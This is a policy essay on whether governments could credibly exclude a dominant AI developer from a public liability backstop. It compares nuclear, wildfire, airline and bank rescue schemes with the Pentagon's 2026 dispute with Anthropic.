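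A doubling can still leave the chance of a rescue high. Suppose lenders lose nothing in a rescue and a fixed share of their money without one. The premium they charge for risk is then proportional to the chance that no rescue comes, so a premium 2.7 times as large means that this chance has also become 2.7 times as large:

1 − q₂ = 2.7 × (1 − q₁)

Here q₁ and q₂ are lenders' estimates of the chance of a rescue before and after the reforms. The table shows results for a few invented starting points.

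| Chance of a rescue before the reforms | Chance of a rescue after the reforms |
|---|---|
| 95% | 87% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 70% | 19% |

In the earlier two-stage example, the developer's owners complied if they put the chance of a rescue below about 42 percent. Only the last row falls below that threshold. The calculation is crude, and it uses lenders' beliefs in place of owners', but it shows why a lower expectation of rescue does not by itself prove that a threat has become credible.

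The Financial Services Forum, which represents large American banks, cites the research as evidence that the reforms worked. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though the finding does support it. However, the data end just before the failures of 2023, so they cannot show whether lenders changed their minds after governments protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and arranged a takeover of Credit Suisse.

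### Whether 2023 was a success

There is a good case that the American response succeeded. The shareholders of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank were wiped out, the managers lost their jobs, and other banks paid the cost. The post-2008 laws worked if their purpose was to stop the public from saving the owners of reckless banks.

Congress had made it difficult to save a bank's shareholders but left officials free to save its depositors, and in 2023 they saved only the depositors. This suggests that legislation has changed who loses in a rescue more than whether a rescue happens. That matters for excluding an AI developer from a backstop, because exclusion is also aimed mainly at owners.

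There are two problems with calling that enough. First, protected depositors, like the creditors Stern and Feldman worried about, have less reason to watch the bank. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress had limited deposit insurance partly so that large depositors would watch their banks. Second, the prospect of losing everything did not make Silicon Valley Bank careful, just as it had not made Lehman careful. Its executives kept buying long-term bonds while breaching the bank's own risk limits, according to Legge's account of the judgment, and its finance chief received his largest cash bonus, about $1.4 million, in 2021.

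Laws against rescues can also weaken when no crisis is under way. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to reduce the planning that large banks must do for their own failure (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*). Meanwhile, Congress has added some scrutiny through a recent law that requires the regulator of a failed bank to report on how it supervised the bank, and widens the GAO's review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). This scrutiny will come after officials have decided whom to protect.

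## How nuclear, wildfire and other liability funds treat an operator too important to lose

Nuclear and wildfire funds are a closer model for an AI backstop than bank rescues are, because they protect people who may have had no dealings with the company that harmed them. A bank rescue mainly protects people who chose to lend to the bank or keep money there. The funds also cover companies that a government can hardly do without, since a whole region may get its electricity from one utility.

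### American nuclear plants

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* lists 95 reactors in this pool and puts its size at about $15 billion. With a 5 percent surcharge, the insurance and the pool can total about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

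Reactor owners commit money to the pool in advance but pay it only after an accident. Each owes at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so the industry would need more than six years to pay its full share. If victims need the money sooner, the NRC can ask Congress to advance it, and the industry repays the Treasury with interest.

The state's layer is vaguer than the AI proposals modelled on it. The Act caps the industry's liability for one accident at the total of the two layers. For losses above the cap, the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate the public in full. It specifies no amount or source of money, though it leaves Congress free to tax the nuclear industry. The NRC promises to pay claims only on behalf of licensees that need less than $560 million of private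 protection, which excludes the large reactors. If a nuclear accident cost $30 billion, Congress would have to decide what to do about the last $13.7 billion.

Misconduct does not end a nuclear plant owner's liability coverage. The coverage begins with the plant's license and lasts as long as the plant operates. After a severe release of radiation, the owner and its insurers generally cannot dispute fault, so arguments over blame do not delay payments to victims.

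The NRC punishes owners through their licenses. It can suspend or revoke the license of an owner that lets its insurance lapse. *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), also lets it act if an owner refuses to pay its share after an accident. The NRC may pay the share itself and take a claim on everything the owner has. Victims then have the money before the NRC moves against the license for failure to repay. If the owner can afford to repay the NRC but doesn't within 120 days, the NRC moves to suspend its license for 30 days and may then end it.

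Owners must also prove every year that they could pay their share, for instance with a bond, a letter of credit or accounts that show enough cash. This makes an owner less likely to be judgment-proof, but only for its share of $158 million per reactor.

Nobody knows whether the NRC would close a plant that many people relied on if its owner did not pay, because the Act has never been applied to an operator that could not pay. No American accident has used up even the first layer of insurance. The most expensive was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where insurers had $140 million available and paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. They paid quickly, and gave evacuated families money for living expenses.

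A threat to take away a license is probably more credible against a reactor owner than it would be against an AI developer. A regulator can close one reactor out of 95 and leave the rest of the owner's business alone, but if a developer serves most of its customers with one model, closing that model would cut most of them off.

Price-Anderson has separate rules for contractors that run nuclear facilities for the Department of Energy. The government covers their entire liability, up to $16.6 billion per accident. The department can fine them for safety violations, and employees or directors who knowingly and willfully break nuclear safety rules can face criminal penalties. The government can therefore punish a contractor it depends on without reducing the money available to victims. For nonprofit contractors, however, the fines cannot exceed the fees they earn under the contract.

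### Tokyo Electric after Fukushima

Japan's nuclear liability law was tested in March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the largest utility in Asia. The law makes a nuclear operator liable without limit, even if it was not at fault, unless the damage was caused by "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character". If that exception had applied, TEPCO would have owed the victims nothing, and the government would have had to help them itself.

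The government decided the exception did not apply. Commentaries in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Japan's Compensation System for Nuclear Damage* (2012) explain why. When parliament debated the law in 1961, officials said the exception was for events beyond all imagination, not ordinary acts of God. Earthquakes as strong and tsunamis as high as those of 2011 had already occurred elsewhere or in the past. Yukio Edano, then the chief cabinet secretary, added that people had known about the risk (Saito and Layne, Reuters, 2011). Only a court could have settled the matter, but TEPCO accepted the government's view when it asked for aid on May 10.

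Japan's government held TEPCO, a dominant operator, to a harsh liability rule when leniency was most tempting. It also refused to cap the company's liability, although some people involved in the talks thought TEPCO's bondholders needed a cap. This refusal was easier than it looks, because excusing TEPCO would have moved the bill to the state, while holding it liable left open who would supply the money.

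TEPCO could not have paid all the compensation for the Fukushima nuclear accident by itself. The law required it to arrange 120 billion yen of cover for the Fukushima Daiichi plant, about $1.5 billion at the time. Private insurers did not cover earthquakes and tsunamis, so the government had sold TEPCO that part of the cover for an annual fee, and the government paid out the full amount. JP Morgan estimated that compensation could cost TEPCO 2 trillion yen in the first financial year, nearly 17 times the cover.

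Some people wanted TEPCO to go through bankruptcy, arguing that a rescue would protect the shareholders and lenders of a company that was in effect insolvent. The government objected mainly that bankruptcy would hurt the accident victims. TEPCO's bondholders had a legal right to be paid before the victims, most victims would have had to wait until the proceedings ended, and in a liquidation they could not have claimed for damage that appeared later. Officials also worried about the electricity supply and the work on the damaged reactors. A law that put victims ahead of bondholders would have removed part of the case for a rescue.

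The government attached six conditions to its aid. TEPCO had to accept that compensation would have no upper limit, cut its costs as far as it could, let an outside committee examine its finances, and ask its lenders to help. The other two conditions covered work at the damaged plant, including worker safety, and a stable electricity supply.

A new public corporation then passed money to TEPCO, which could spend it only on compensation. The money was formally a grant, but it works much like a loan because the corporation must repay the Treasury from what it collects from nuclear operators. All of them pay a regular contribution, which they can add to customers' bills. TEPCO also pays a special contribution out of its profits.

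The state took control of TEPCO in July 2012. It put 1 trillion yen into the company for 50.11 percent of the voting rights, with an option to raise this to 75.84 percent if TEPCO failed to carry out reforms, according to Japan Today's *TEPCO gets Y1 tril in public funds, putting it under gov't control*. This brought the total public money in TEPCO to about 3.5 trillion yen, or $43.8 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco gets government bail-out*. By then the shares had lost about 94 percent of their value since the day before the disaster, according to Eco-Business' *Tepco under state control as government gets shares for cash*. So although the company survived, for its shareholders this was close to a punitive rescue, much as at AIG.

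*Nuclear Damage Compensation in Japan*, a legal article, argues that the goal of compensating victims justifies both Japan's rescue of TEPCO and its refusal to excuse the company from liability. The two decisions are consistent, because Japan made TEPCO liable for all the damage and then made sure it could pay.

Only a group of private insurers shut TEPCO out. In January 2012 they refused to renew their policy for Fukushima Daiichi because, from a technical standpoint, the accident was still going on. The law still required TEPCO to have cover, so the company had to deposit 120 billion yen of its own money. It might otherwise have used that money for compensation, according to Japanese experts in the Nuclear Energy Agency's volume. A government that excluded an AI developer during an accident but still required it to find other cover could make the same mistake of tying up money that might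 have gone to compensation.

In November 2026, Japan's Board of Audit estimated that the state would recover its money in fiscal 2050 at the earliest, and 15 years later if TEPCO's share price did not change, according to 日本時事新聞 (2026). The state needs the shares to rise, so it has a reason to go easy on TEPCO, as the American government had with AIG. TEPCO may also let outside companies take a majority stake in its non-nuclear business, according to Nippon.com's *TEPCO May Give Outside Firms Majority Stake in Nonnuclear Biz* (2026).

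Japan has kept its rule of unlimited liability. Power companies later asked for a limit, with the state responsible for anything above it. According to JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association, the proposal failed because people living near the plants and the wider public were unlikely to accept it.

### California's wildfire fund

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies power to much of northern California, was too important for the state to lose, despite its bad safety record. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, after its equipment had started a series of deadly fires. That July, the state passed AB 1054, which created a fund to pay claims from fires caused by California's three big private utilities. The fund was to have about $21 billion, from the utilities' shareholders and customers.

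PG&E could join California's wildfire fund only on stricter terms than other utilities. Only utilities that were not in insolvency proceedings on July 12, 2019 could set up the fund, according to the statute's text on Legalfina. To join, PG&E had to leave bankruptcy by June 30, 2020, under a plan that dealt with its victims' claims and was accepted by the state's utility regulator. The regulator had to consider the company's management structure and safety history, and the plan could not raise customers' bills on average. For fires that PG&E caused before it left bankruptcy, the fund would pay at most 40 percent of a claim.

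For about a year, California kept its largest utility partly outside the fund. The threat of exclusion worked to the extent that PG&E finished its reorganisation almost exactly on time. But lawmakers had offered the company a way to join from the start, and they needed it to succeed. If PG&E had missed the deadline, they would have had to either extend it or leave millions of people with a utility that could not pay for the damage from its next fire.

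Once a utility belongs to the fund, its conduct affects how much it must pay back. According to the California Wildfire Fund's *Participating Utility Companies*, the fund pays eligible claims first, and the regulator then examines how the utility behaved. The utility repays nothing if it acted prudently, but otherwise must repay the fund in proportion to its fault, up to a cap.

A utility can lose the cap either by having no valid safety certificate when the fire started or by acting with "conscious or willful disregard of the rights and safety of others". A state safety office issues the certificates, which utilities have to renew each year. According to *Landmark Legislation Creates New Wildfire Fund and Overhauls California's Approach*, a summary by the law firm Nossaman, utilities received the cap in exchange for agreeing to pay into the fund.

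Suppose a fire leads to $10 billion in claims and the utility's cap is $4 billion. These invented figures illustrate what each finding would cost.

| What the state finds | What the utility repays |
|---|---|
| It acted prudently | Nothing |
| It was 30 percent to blame | $3 billion |
| It was entirely to blame, but had a certificate | $4 billion |
| It was entirely to blame and had no certificate | $10 billion |
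| It willfully disregarded people's safety and was entirely to blame | $10 billion |

In this example a valid certificate could save the utility $6 billion, but the victims receive the same amount in every row. A regulator can therefore punish the company without putting the victims' compensation at risk. Japan ruled out bankruptcy for TEPCO because it was worried about who would look after the victims.

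California does not appear to have removed a utility's cap, although public descriptions of the fund do not settle the matter. Removing one would be a hard decision, because an order to repay $10 billion could bankrupt a utility that might have survived an order to repay $4 billion. Serizawa (2025), who directs the state office that represents utility customers, wrote that bankruptcy does nothing to lower electricity rates, improve reliability or reduce the risk of fires. If even the customers' advocate sees so little to gain from a bankruptcy, a utility may doubt that the state would cause one.

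The time inconsistency problem therefore returns, in a milder form, when the state has to collect. The victims already have their money, so the regulator can take months to decide or let the utility pay in instalments.

The Eaton Fire of January 2025 also showed that a single fire could leave the other two utilities without the protection they had paid for. It burned in Southern California Edison's service area, and a state council reported in July that claims against the company could use up the whole fund, according to the Daily Journal. That September the state passed SB 254, which added $18 billion and which Kuang, in *Add $18 billion to California wildfire recovery fund*, describes as a response to Eaton claims running down the fund.

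Lawmakers enlarged the fund before the regulator had judged Edison's part in the fire, because the regulator reviews a utility's conduct only after the fund has paid. The fund's future therefore did not depend on what the review found. SB 254 also changed the period over which the state applies the cap, according to Legal Planet's *California Wonders if it is Doing Wildfire Risk All Wrong* (2025).

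The same law ordered a study of how California should pay for natural catastrophes. CAOC, an association of lawyers who sue on behalf of consumers, complains that the study did not evaluate the utilities' conduct, and it wants independent audits of what they spend on fire prevention. Its members earn money from suing utilities, but the complaint raises a real problem for any such scheme, because a safety certificate that can save a company billions of dollars is only as reliable as the inspection behind it.

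### Airlines after September 2001

Nuclear and wildfire funds had conditions because legislators had time to write them, which the American government did not have in September 2001. Within days of the attacks, insurers told airlines they would cancel most of their cover for harm to people on the ground from terrorism or war. Airlines could not keep flying without this cover because the banks and leasing companies that owned many of their aircraft required it.

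On September 22, eleven days after the attacks, President Bush signed a law that let the government sell this cover for domestic flights as well as international ones. The cover was open to American airlines generally, and officials did not try to screen them by the quality of their security. The law also allowed the government to limit an airline's liability to third parties for a terrorist attack to $100 million. Congress meant the insurance to be temporary but kept extending it, and it lasted until December 2014.

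Insurers can still withdraw cover quickly. According to CSIS, they removed war-risk cover for ships in the Strait of Hormuz on March 5, 2026. If they withdrew cover from AI developers after a disaster, a government without a scheme ready would probably offer cover to everyone at once and leave safety conditions for later, as it did in 2001. That is a reason to settle the conditions early, even under Allen's plan to hold the backstop in reserve.

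Governments have also cut off insurance deliberately. In 2012 the United States and its European allies did this to tankers carrying Iranian oil. Almost every major oil port requires ships to have liability insurance, so the tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply. Exclusion can therefore be devastating to a company that may not operate without cover. But these governments wanted to stop the shipments, whereas a government that threatened a dominant AI developer in this way would want the developer to keep operating.

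### Charging the operator instead of removing its cover

Governments have rarely removed an important operator's cover under these schemes. They have usually changed what the operator has to repay or punished it in another way.

| Who has the cover | What serious misconduct can cost | Has the state shut out a dominant operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large American reactors | The plant's license | No accident has tested this |
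| American nuclear weapons and research contractors | Fines, and criminal penalties for individuals | The law relies on penalties instead |
| TEPCO | Control of the company, and payments out of profit for decades | No |
| California's three big utilities | Repayment of claims, without a cap in the worst cases | Only in part, while PG&E was bankrupt |
| American airlines after 2001 | Nothing under the insurance itself | No |

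The government took control of TEPCO as a condition of funding it. This was not strictly a penalty for misconduct, because TEPCO's liability did not depend on fault. An equally careful operator hit by the same wave would have faced the same liability.

This pattern makes sense because removing the cover would hurt the victims and require a court or regulator to establish misconduct in the weeks after an accident, when the first payments fall due. If the state pays first and recovers the money later, it has time to find out what happened. The same order of payment could work for AI.

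These cases do not show that a government can never exclude a dominant company, because most of these operators were monopolies. Households in Tokyo could not switch electricity suppliers in 2011, and a Californian whose home is connected to PG&E's wires cannot easily switch to another company's. Governments kept these companies covered partly because nobody could replace them. A frontier AI developer has competitors that might be able to replace it, as Sacks pointed out in 2025.

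However, monopolies are also unusually good at repaying. TEPCO can spread its debt over decades because millions of customers will still need electricity, and regulators can set prices that keep a utility solvent. An AI developer has no such guarantee. After a disaster, its customers might leave for a competitor and its best engineers might follow, so it might never pay a bill that it could otherwise have paid over 25 years.

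A government would therefore need to know whether a developer's customers could leave. If they could not, the state could keep the developer covered and collect repayment from its later income, as Japan is trying to do. If they could, repayment would be a weak threat, but the government could more easily tolerate the consequences of excluding the developer. The hardest developer to discipline would be one that the armed forces could not replace for a year or two but that most of its paying customers could leave within weeks.

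## Whether a government and an economy can do without a leading developer

The American armed forces spent much of 2026 replacing Claude, the model made by Anthropic, one of the country's leading AI developers. Claude was running in their classified systems when the Pentagon fell out with the company in February. The government gave itself six months to remove it, and by September officials expected to need about seven. This only partly tested whether a state can exclude a dominant developer, because the decision was not about insurance and Anthropic was never close to failing. It is still the best evidence of how long a government takes to stop using such a developer.

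### The dispute over military use

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a dispute began that autumn over the Pentagon's wish to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those against using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

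On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers to choose from. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats rest on opposite assumptions, because a ban is practical only if the government can manage without the supplier, and a government has little reason to compel a supplier it could easily replace.

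Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that already used it six months to stop. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, relying on two laws.

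The government carried out a threat against a company whose product it valued, but it took little immediate risk, because the order let the armed forces keep using Claude while they looked for a replacement.

### How long it took to leave

Some civilian agencies stopped using Anthropic's models almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude on the day of the order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within about a week.

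The armed forces could not move so quickly. They used Claude in the attack on Iran the weekend after the ban, according to two sources cited in CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. On March 17 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use there, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

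The Pentagon's order set a 180-day limit, which expired at the start of September. On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that Maven, a Palantir system that helps commanders analyse intelligence and find targets, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Stanley's estimate suggests that Maven was still running on Claude well into the spring.

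OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were among the replacements. Michael said that people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He had an interest in saying so, since he had written the memo justifying the ban. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. That official mainly blamed the military's software, which did not let users build agents or connect a model to their inboxes, so the comparison is weak evidence about the replacement models.

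Other companies bore part of the cost. Trade associations told the court that their members had lost contracts and would have to redesign products they sold to the government. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

The phaseout also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful, although Amodei had already offered to help the Pentagon switch. A developer bankrupted by an accident might be unable to help even under such threats, because its engineers could leave and it might have no money to pay those who stayed. An order under the Defense Production Act would have the same weakness, since a company that cannot pay for electricity cannot keep supplying the service.

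However, some military users might not notice their supplier's failure for a while. The court found it undisputed that once Anthropic has delivered a model for the Pentagon's systems, it cannot alter the model or shut it down. The installed copy does not degrade by itself, so the Pentagon could go on using it for some time after its developer collapsed, as long as somebody ran the computers and the model had not caused the accident. Most businesses, by contrast, reach a model over the internet, on computers that the developer or a cloud company pays for, and could lose it on the day the payments stop.

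Michael told reporters that relying on a single AI model had been a mistake, whether or not the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic. In the earlier two-stage model, buying from several developers reduces D, the damage from refusing to rescue any one of them. The Pentagon would therefore find it easier to cut off a developer now than it did in February.

### Agencies that kept talking to Anthropic

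By April other parts of the government were interested in Anthropic again, and officials who had called it a danger to national security in March were seeking its help. On April 7 the company announced Mythos, a model it was deploying to help defend computer systems against attack. Ten days later Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. According to news reports that the judge cited, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it around then. The court in California had already suspended the government-wide ban, so this was not simply defiance of the president's order.

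The disagreement became public in September. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and that the company had done what the government asked. Michael replied the next day that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

Exclusion has worked if a developer regains its cover because it has started to meet the conditions. But if it regains its cover because it has built something the government wants, the next developer will learn that a good enough product makes up for breaking the rules. Lutnick's remark fits the first case, and the interest in Mythos fits the second. Putting one agency in charge of exclusion would probably not prevent the second, because other agencies could still buy the excluded developer's products.

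### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, and ruled against most of them on August 27. The law at issue concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system, and she found no reason to think Anthropic would do that. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand.

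Much of her evidence came from the officials themselves. Hegseth had publicly accused Anthropic of "arrogance". The measures came a day after Amodei's public refusal and affected companies whose dealings with Anthropic had nothing to do with the military. The Pentagon was still negotiating on March 4, the day after the formal designation, when Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

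The other law Hegseth used dates from 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions made under it. On April 8 that court declined to suspend the designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with the military's supply of AI during a war.

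On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working, even with good intentions. The judges accepted that Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. They also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that they took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model could shut down during an operation.

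Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law to address deception and subversion, and that a contractor openly enforcing its own restrictions was doing neither.

Both rulings stand for now. The D.C. Circuit panel's majority said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so one designation is void and the other remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

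Thayer, who also filed a brief on the government's side in Washington, writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to forbid a military contractor to use Claude in its unrelated commercial work.

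### What an excluded developer would argue

Any government that withdraws backstop cover from one developer should expect a lawsuit claiming retaliation. Large AI companies often comment on government policy, so an excluded developer could nearly always point to a recent criticism it had made and say that this was the real reason for its exclusion.

The two rulings suggest that a narrow exclusion would be more likely to survive in court. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but held that these measures went far beyond ending a contract. Courts give a government more freedom when it acts as a party to a contract than when it uses its wider power over the public, and withdrawing cover under an agreement that the developer had signed would be closer to ending a contract. The Washington majority's view that refusing an essential term is a lawful ground for exclusion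 would also help the government, if it survives a rehearing.

A court could still delay an exclusion. If a judge suspended a regulator's decision to withdraw a developer's cover, and the developer then caused a disaster, the state might have to pay for a company it had tried to exclude. Assigning all such cases to one court, as Congress did in the 2018 law, would at least stop a developer from choosing the court most likely to help it.

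Lin also concluded, from the government's own filing, that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment simply by accepting the Pentagon's terms. The Washington majority saw the events differently. Whichever account is right, any threat, including one to withdraw public cover, gives owners little reason to comply if they think officials will carry it out anyway.

Developers may also worry that the conditions will change. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions that the company considered necessary for safety, whereas a backstop is supposed to punish developers for neglecting safety. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the government's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that sided with Anthropic in court, complains of the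 uncertainty this creates for contractors. If overseers could adjust a backstop's conditions, as Stetler proposes, a future administration might use the conditions to demand weaker safeguards. A developer would then have less reason to build its safety practices around them.

### Lockheed in 1971

Half a century earlier, in 1971, the government chose to rescue Lockheed, the largest American military contractor, which was close to bankruptcy. Lockheed had lost money on a military transport plane, but its immediate problem was a civilian airliner, the TriStar, whose engine maker, Rolls-Royce, had collapsed that February. In August Congress agreed to guarantee up to $250 million of new bank loans to Lockheed, by margins of three votes in the House and one in the Senate.

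Lockheed also had rivals in 1971. Boeing and McDonnell Douglas built large aircraft, and a bankruptcy court could have kept Lockheed's weapons factories open. Leicht attributes the rescue to Lockheed's importance for military production, but jobs mattered too, and Treasury Secretary John Connally defended the guarantee largely as a way to protect them. Banks had already lent Lockheed hundreds of millions of dollars, and airlines had paid in advance for planes they had not received.

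The Pentagon did not have to consider anything like this in 2026. Anthropic had plenty of other customers, and nobody's savings or wages depended on whether the military renewed a contract. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Lin gave little weight to this growth as evidence that the ban was harmless, because her court had suspended much of the ban. Even so, the $200 million military agreement was small beside the rest of the company's business.

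Lockheed's guarantee later came close to testing whether the government would exclude a company it had backed. In 1975 Lockheed admitted paying more than $20 million in bribes and similar payments abroad to win orders. The government left the guarantee in place, and Lockheed's chairman and president resigned the following February. American law did not yet forbid companies to bribe foreign officials, so Lockheed had not clearly broken a condition. Still, withdrawing the guarantee could have caused the bankruptcy that Congress had voted to prevent, and losing two executives was much less disruptive. Lockheed stopped using the guarantee in 1977, and the government earned fees and lost nothing.

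### How easily customers could switch

An AI developer is easier to replace when its rivals' models are about as good, and no company held the lead for long in the autumn of 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on October 28. By November 17, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The next day Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which came third overall but scored about as well on coding agent tasks as Anthropic's best models, at roughly half the cost per task.

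This supports Sacks's argument that other companies would step in if one failed. It also fits Michael's statement to reporters that the leader changes every month and perhaps every week. A customer that lost the best model could often switch to one only a few weeks behind it.

However, rankings measure average performance on tests, while a customer cares how well a model does its particular work. Michael himself said the Pentagon's new models had different strengths depending on the mission. A hospital that had checked one model's advice on drug doses would have to check its replacement's advice too, even if both models had the same overall score. A model can also lead the rankings without being available to the customers who need a replacement. Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users when it took first place.

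The interest in Mythos also suggests that a developer can be replaceable for most purposes but have one ability that the government badly wants and cannot readily find elsewhere. Its bargaining power may last only until a rival catches up, but a few months would be long enough for an accident and a decision about a rescue.

Rivals would also need enough computing power to serve the failed developer's customers. If five developers each had a fifth of the market and one failed, the other four would need 25 percent more capacity. If the failed developer had 40 percent of the market, the rest would need about 67 percent more. They could rent the failed developer's data centres, but only after agreeing terms with the owners and moving their own models in. The need for extra capacity is a serious constraint because three providers account for most deployments.

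The state could pay to keep the failed developer running while customers moved. Fortune reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. With $17 billion in revenue, it was therefore spending about $5.9 billion a month. The table uses these figures to estimate the cost of running the developer for seven months, about as long as the Pentagon expected its own move to take.

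| What customers do during the seven months | Approximate cost to the state |
|---|---|
| All keep paying | $1.3 billion |
| Half of the revenue disappears | $21 billion |
| All stop paying | $41 billion |

These estimates include the cost of developing new models, which a state closing the company would not need to fund, so they are probably high in that respect. But they leave out any payments that suppliers could demand early. Even so, keeping the services running for seven months would cost far less than the $280 billion in damages the developer in the earlier example owed.

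### Who else would lose money

Suppliers, as well as customers, have a stake in a developer's survival. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing power and other infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate and nearly seven times the $131 billion it had on hand. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, so the commitments may be easier to meet than the comparison with revenue suggests. But they were clearly made on the assumption that growth would continue.

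Most of Anthropic's commitments are for services that suppliers have yet to provide, whereas Lehman had already received and spent the money it owed. If Anthropic failed, a cloud company would lose an expected sale but keep its chips and buildings, so its loss would be the difference between Anthropic's agreed price and what another customer would pay. If other customers paid 20 percent less, suppliers would together lose about $179 billion on the full $895 billion, spread over the life of the contracts.

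Debt makes such losses more dangerous. In September 2025 the software company Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds, two weeks after reports that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from it over roughly five years. A company that borrows to build for one large customer must repay its lenders even if it loses that customer. The lenders may then press the government to save the developer, although they never lent it money.

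AI spending also affects the wider economy, and Sacks credited it with half of GDP growth. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and Axios, in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), attributes an upward revision partly to business investment fuelled by AI. Such figures make the country look more dependent on AI companies than it is. Much of the money goes on imported chips, and buying them adds nothing to American output. The figures also include spending by the whole industry, and many of its data centres would be built without any one developer.

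### One failure or several

The losses depend heavily on whether other developers are financially healthy. Suppose a developer has agreed to rent a data centre for $1.5 billion a year, and the owner must pay its lenders $1.1 billion a year. The table shows who would lose at different rents, ignoring running costs. All the figures are invented.

| What happens | Rent a year | What the owner has after paying lenders |
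|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps paying | $1.5 billion | $400 million |
| It fails alone, and a rival rents the building for 20 percent less | $1.2 billion | $100 million |
| Several developers fail, and the rent falls by 60 percent | $600 million | Nothing, and the lenders are $500 million short |

When one developer fails, the owner of the data centre loses three-quarters of its income after debt payments, but the lenders still get their money. When several fail, the lenders lose money too, and they may stop financing other projects. The government would have much less reason to rescue a developer that fails alone.

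If several developers failed, no healthy rival would be left to take over their computers, staff or customers. Investment would fall across the industry, and share prices probably would too. The government would then face the pressure for a general rescue that Farhi and Tirole describe. The Pentagon's experience is no guide here, because OpenAI and xAI were doing well when it needed them.

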